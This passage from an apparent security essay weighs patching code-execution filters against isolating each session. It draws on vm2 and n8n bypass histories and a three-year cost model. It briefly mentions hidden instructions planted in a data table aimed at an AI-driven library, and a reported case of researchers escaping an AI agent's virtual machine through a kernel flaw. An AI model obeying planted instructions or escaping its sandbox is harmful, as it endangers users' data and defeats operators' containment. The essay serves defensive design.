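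The list of what the process could reach may also show how urgent a design change is. OSV's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) describes a flaw in n8n's Python restrictions that lets an attacker take over the whole installation if n8n runs the code in "internal" mode. In "external" mode, the attacker's code runs in a container separate from the main server.

### Four questions about the design

The team should start with the control's history of bypasses when deciding whether to change the design. One bypass may be an ordinary bug, but a second that achieves the same effect by a different route suggests that more will follow.

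The team should then ask whether the control blocks a list of bad inputs or limits what code can reach, because a list will probably need fixing again.

The number of users who share the process determines the damage from the next bypass.

Finally, the team has to estimate how long a migration would take, because it will need patches and temporary limits until the migration is finished. A six-month migration is no reason to keep the old design, but the team can't rely on it to fix a bypass that was just reported.

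### vm2: the same design and more bypasses

vm2 is a library that runs untrusted JavaScript inside an application's own process. It puts a layer of stand-in objects between the untrusted code and the application, and this layer checks what passes between them. The design has more in common with pysandbox than with a container.

Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023) counted eight security advisories, almost all for escapes, in the year before vm2's maintainers discontinued the project in 2023. In vm2's *Discontinued*, a maintainer wrote that he could not fix vulnerabilities a researcher had found. The maintainers told users not to run vm2 in production and to consider isolated-vm, a library that gives untrusted code its own memory.

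vm2's maintainers later revived it with the same basic design. A new escape followed in January 2026, and Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* compared the repairs to whack-a-mole. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists 45 advisories under 2026. Many of these flaws can be exploited only if the application permits a risky module, and some only let code crash the application or run past its time limit. The higher number may also mean that more people are looking for flaws.

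At least ten of the 45 advisories (22%) describe a gap in an earlier fix or a way to bypass that fix. The true number may be higher, because advisories don't always mention the earlier fix. The 22% isn't the share of fixes that failed, since one incomplete fix can lead to several advisories.

For example, vm2 has a setting that lets sandboxed code create further sandboxes, which its documentation warns is a security risk. Sinha (2026), in *vm2*, reported that hostile code could use this setting to create an inner sandbox with any permissions, even if the developer had set module loading to "false". The maintainers made vm2 refuse to start with that combination, but if a developer left out the module setting, vm2 still started and the code could still escape. A later version of the check accepted an empty list as the module setting, which again left the escape open. The maintainers had blocked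 particular ways of writing a dangerous configuration, much as a filter blocks particular ways of writing a dangerous program.

vm2's maintainers are frank about all this. They expect people to find new bypasses, say that vm2 should not be the only line of defence, and strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

### n8n: a new design halfway through the series

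The first flaw in this n8n series was disclosed on 19 December 2025 (GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025)). It let a logged-in user write an expression that ran any code with n8n's permissions. n8n strengthened its restrictions, but on 27 January Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, described a bypass rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Further bypasses became public on 4 February (GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026)), 25 February (GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026)) and 22 July (GitLab's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026)), making five disclosures in 215 days for one component.

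Meanwhile, n8n was building a replacement that runs expressions in a separate compartment of the JavaScript engine, with its own memory. Snyk's *@n8n/expression-runtime* dates an early version to 23 February 2026. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the replacement became the default in version 2.35.0, released that summer, so the change took roughly half a year. The replacement needs only modest extra resources, since by default n8n keeps one compartment ready and limits each to about 128 MB of memory.

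People still find bypasses, but the later one described in SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* doesn't affect installations that use the new default engine. Those on the old engine need another patch. n8n plans to phase out the old engine, although the workflow editor in users' browsers still uses it by default.

The new engine has also needed a security patch. According to Corgea's *n8n*, a user could tamper with a built-in object in n8n's main process and make the service unavailable. n8n fixed this before the new engine became the default. The stated damage was an outage, an improvement over the old engine's flaws, which let attackers run commands on the server. However, the new engine has not been the default long enough for anyone to know how often it will fail.

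n8n also lets users write longer programs, which it runs in separate processes called task runners. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-27494* describe escapes from the JavaScript and Python versions. If the runner is on n8n's own machine, an attacker could take over that machine. If the runner is external, the attacker might still reach other tasks on the same runner. Moving code off the main server protects the server, but users who share a runner remain exposed to each other.

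The vm2 and n8n records fit what the earlier examples suggested. vm2 kept its design, and more bypasses followed. After n8n changed its design, at least one later bypass no longer worked against the default installation. However, PandasAI, vm2 and n8n are too few to prove a rule, and people hear more about products with repeated bypasses than about products whose first patch held.

### A decision for 1,000 users

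Suppose Monday's report is the example service's third in nine months, so the team expects four a year. The team can keep patching, or it can run each session in its own microVM on AWS's Lambda MicroVMs, estimated earlier at $1,805 a month. Apart from that estimate and the 1.24 users, which come from the earlier exposure formula, the figures below are assumptions. The last column shows the value at which each row, if it alone changed, would reverse the decision over three years.

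| Assumption | Value | Patching is cheaper over three years if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses a year | 4 | below 3.4 |
| Staff days to deal with each bypass | 6 | below 3 |
| Days exposed per bypass | 10 | below 7.6 |
| Chance per exposed day that someone attacks | 0.1% | below 0.076% |
| Damage per exposed user | $1,000 | below $760 |
| Cost of a staff day | $800 | above $1,700 |
| Staff days to migrate | 60 | above 92 |
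| Months until the migration is complete | 4 | above 15 |
| Staff days a year to maintain the sandboxes | 12 | above 24 |
| Sandbox running cost per month | $1,805 | above $2,600 |
| Users exposed per attack after migration | 1.24 | above 27 |

In the shared process, an attack exposes all 1,000 users, so the expected damage is 0.1% × 1,000 × $1,000 = $1,000 per exposed day. After the migration, an attack exposes an average of 1.24 users, which reduces the expected damage to $1.24 per exposed day.

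For the isolated service, we make the worst-case assumption that attackers can bypass the filter 365 days a year, because nobody hurries to patch it any more. During the four-month migration, the team still has to handle bypasses as before.

| | Patching, each year | Migration, first year | Isolated service, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff days | 24 | 76 | 12 |
| Staff cost | $19,200 | $60,800 | $9,600 |
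| Sandbox running cost | $0 | $14,440 | $21,660 |
| Days on which one attack exposes everyone | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| Expected users exposed | 40 | 13.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected damage | $40,000 | $13,600 | $500 |
| Total | $59,200 | $88,800 | $31,800 |

Patching costs about $30,000 less in the first year. The totals are almost equal after two years, and after three the migration has saved about $25,000. A team that will close the service next year should probably keep patching, but a team that expects to run it for three years or more should migrate.

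The result reverses if the team gets three bypasses a year instead of four, or if the migration takes 92 staff days instead of 60. Software projects often overrun by that much. The running cost matters less than one might expect. With AgentCore's code interpreter, at the $550 a month estimated earlier, the reversal point falls from 3.4 bypasses a year to 2.3.

Even with only two bypasses a year, the migration breaks even within three years if each bypass leaves the service exposed for more than 20 days. PandasAI's maintainers needed 19 days for their first fix, and the next bypass was open for at least 132 days after that fix. Our calculation favours patching because it counts only the days after a bypass becomes known, although an attacker may have been using it for months before then.

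An average of 40 exposed users a year here means about a 4% chance each year of exposing all 1,000 at once, or about an 11% chance over three years. If losing the trust of all 20 customers would end the business, the team should migrate even if patching looks somewhat lower in expected cost.

During the four months, the quickest improvement is to take the database password out of the shared process and give the process only the rights of users who are logged in. An attacker could then steal data only from the sessions in memory, about 133 at peak, instead of everyone's. Expected damage would fall to about $133 a day, and patching would then be cheaper than isolating, even over three years.

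But removing the password works only if the attacker takes the data available at the time and leaves. Code in a shared process can alter the application and wait for other users to log in, as Liu and colleagues did in their test copy, and within a month this could again expose nearly all 1,000 users. The team should remove the password first because that takes days rather than months, but should not treat it as a replacement for separate sandboxes.

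The opposite mistake, migrating but copying the database password into every microVM, would be far more expensive because one attack would still expose all 1,000 users. If nobody patches the filter any more, as we assume, expected damage would be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, leaving the team worse off than before it paid for isolation.

### When a patch is enough

Suppose a student uses a library like PandasAI to make charts of public census tables. She is the only user, and she runs it on a spare computer with no passwords or private files. Under the same assumptions, 40 exposed days a year and one exposed user give an expected damage of $40. Installing each update is sensible, but 60 days of engineering would be far too much for so small a risk.

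The exception depends on what the process can reach, however harmless the task is. On the student's ordinary laptop, the same library could read her email and saved passwords. Being the only user doesn't remove the risk, because a census table from an unreliable website could contain hidden instructions. If she has to use that laptop, setting up a ready-made container is worth an hour of her time.

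A small company tool can also qualify. vm2's maintainers think their library may suit internal tools and plugins from vetted authors, provided the developer adds other protections, accepts the risk and watches for updates. This assumes someone still publishes updates. The argument also no longer holds once someone connects the tool to customer data or opens it to the whole company, which can happen without anyone reviewing the original decision.

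### Does isolation only move the patching?

NVIDIA calls containment "the only scalable solution" because each new bypass adds patching work. Our figures for the example service support this. Each additional bypass costs the patching team about $14,800 in staff time and expected damage, and costs the isolated team almost nothing. But the student's case shows that "only" is too strong.

Maintainers have had practical reasons to leave isolation optional. n8n once offered a mode that ran each workflow in its own process, but deprecated it with version 1.0 because it complicated the code for marginal benefit and workflows started much faster without it. n8n acknowledged that one workflow could now use up the memory and crash the whole application.

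n8n later returned to separate processes with task runners, which *Task Runners for Code node* presented as an option users had to switch on. Making them the default meant breaking some existing workflows, and n8n held back such changes until version 2.0. n8n says one convenience function in users' programs stopped working. vm2's maintainers add that code in the same process can exchange objects with the application directly and quickly, while a separate process has to convert and copy all the data.

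These are good reasons for software that both students and banks install, because its maintainers can't know what each installation has access to. They are weaker for the operator of the example service, who knows that 20 companies' data is at stake. n8n once called the benefit of separate processes marginal, but it now isolates both expressions and longer programs by default. Many operators never change a default, so many would run without isolation if they had to turn it on themselves.

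A stronger objection is that isolation software has flaws too, so a team that migrates only exchanges one set of patches for another. n8n's new engine needed a patch before it became the default. It relies on isolated-vm, which vm2's maintainers say is in maintenance mode and depends on manual updates of the JavaScript engine. In July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had used a Linux kernel flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine. A team that isolates its users but neglects updates will eventually be exposed again.

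The objection is right that the patching continues, but a late patch does less harm, because the attacker now needs an escape as well as a bypass. In our calculation, isolation would remain slightly cheaper over three years even if every bypass came with an escape that exposed all 25 users on a host. (This again assumes that the hosts hold no password that opens everyone's records.)

Isolation also changes who writes the patches. Only the example service's own team can fix its filter, while cloud providers and kernel developers maintain the isolation software for a very large number of customers. In the earlier Anthropic example, the standard isolation software held up while the company's own proxy failed, which also suggests that widely used software is more reliable. But that is one company's experience, and Anthropic has more security staff than most operators.

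If the same holds elsewhere, most of the remaining risk is in the parts the operator writes. In the example service, those are the check that ties each session to its owner, the service that performs privileged operations, and the code that collects finished charts. No vendor will patch them, so the team should use the time it no longer spends on filter rules to review them.
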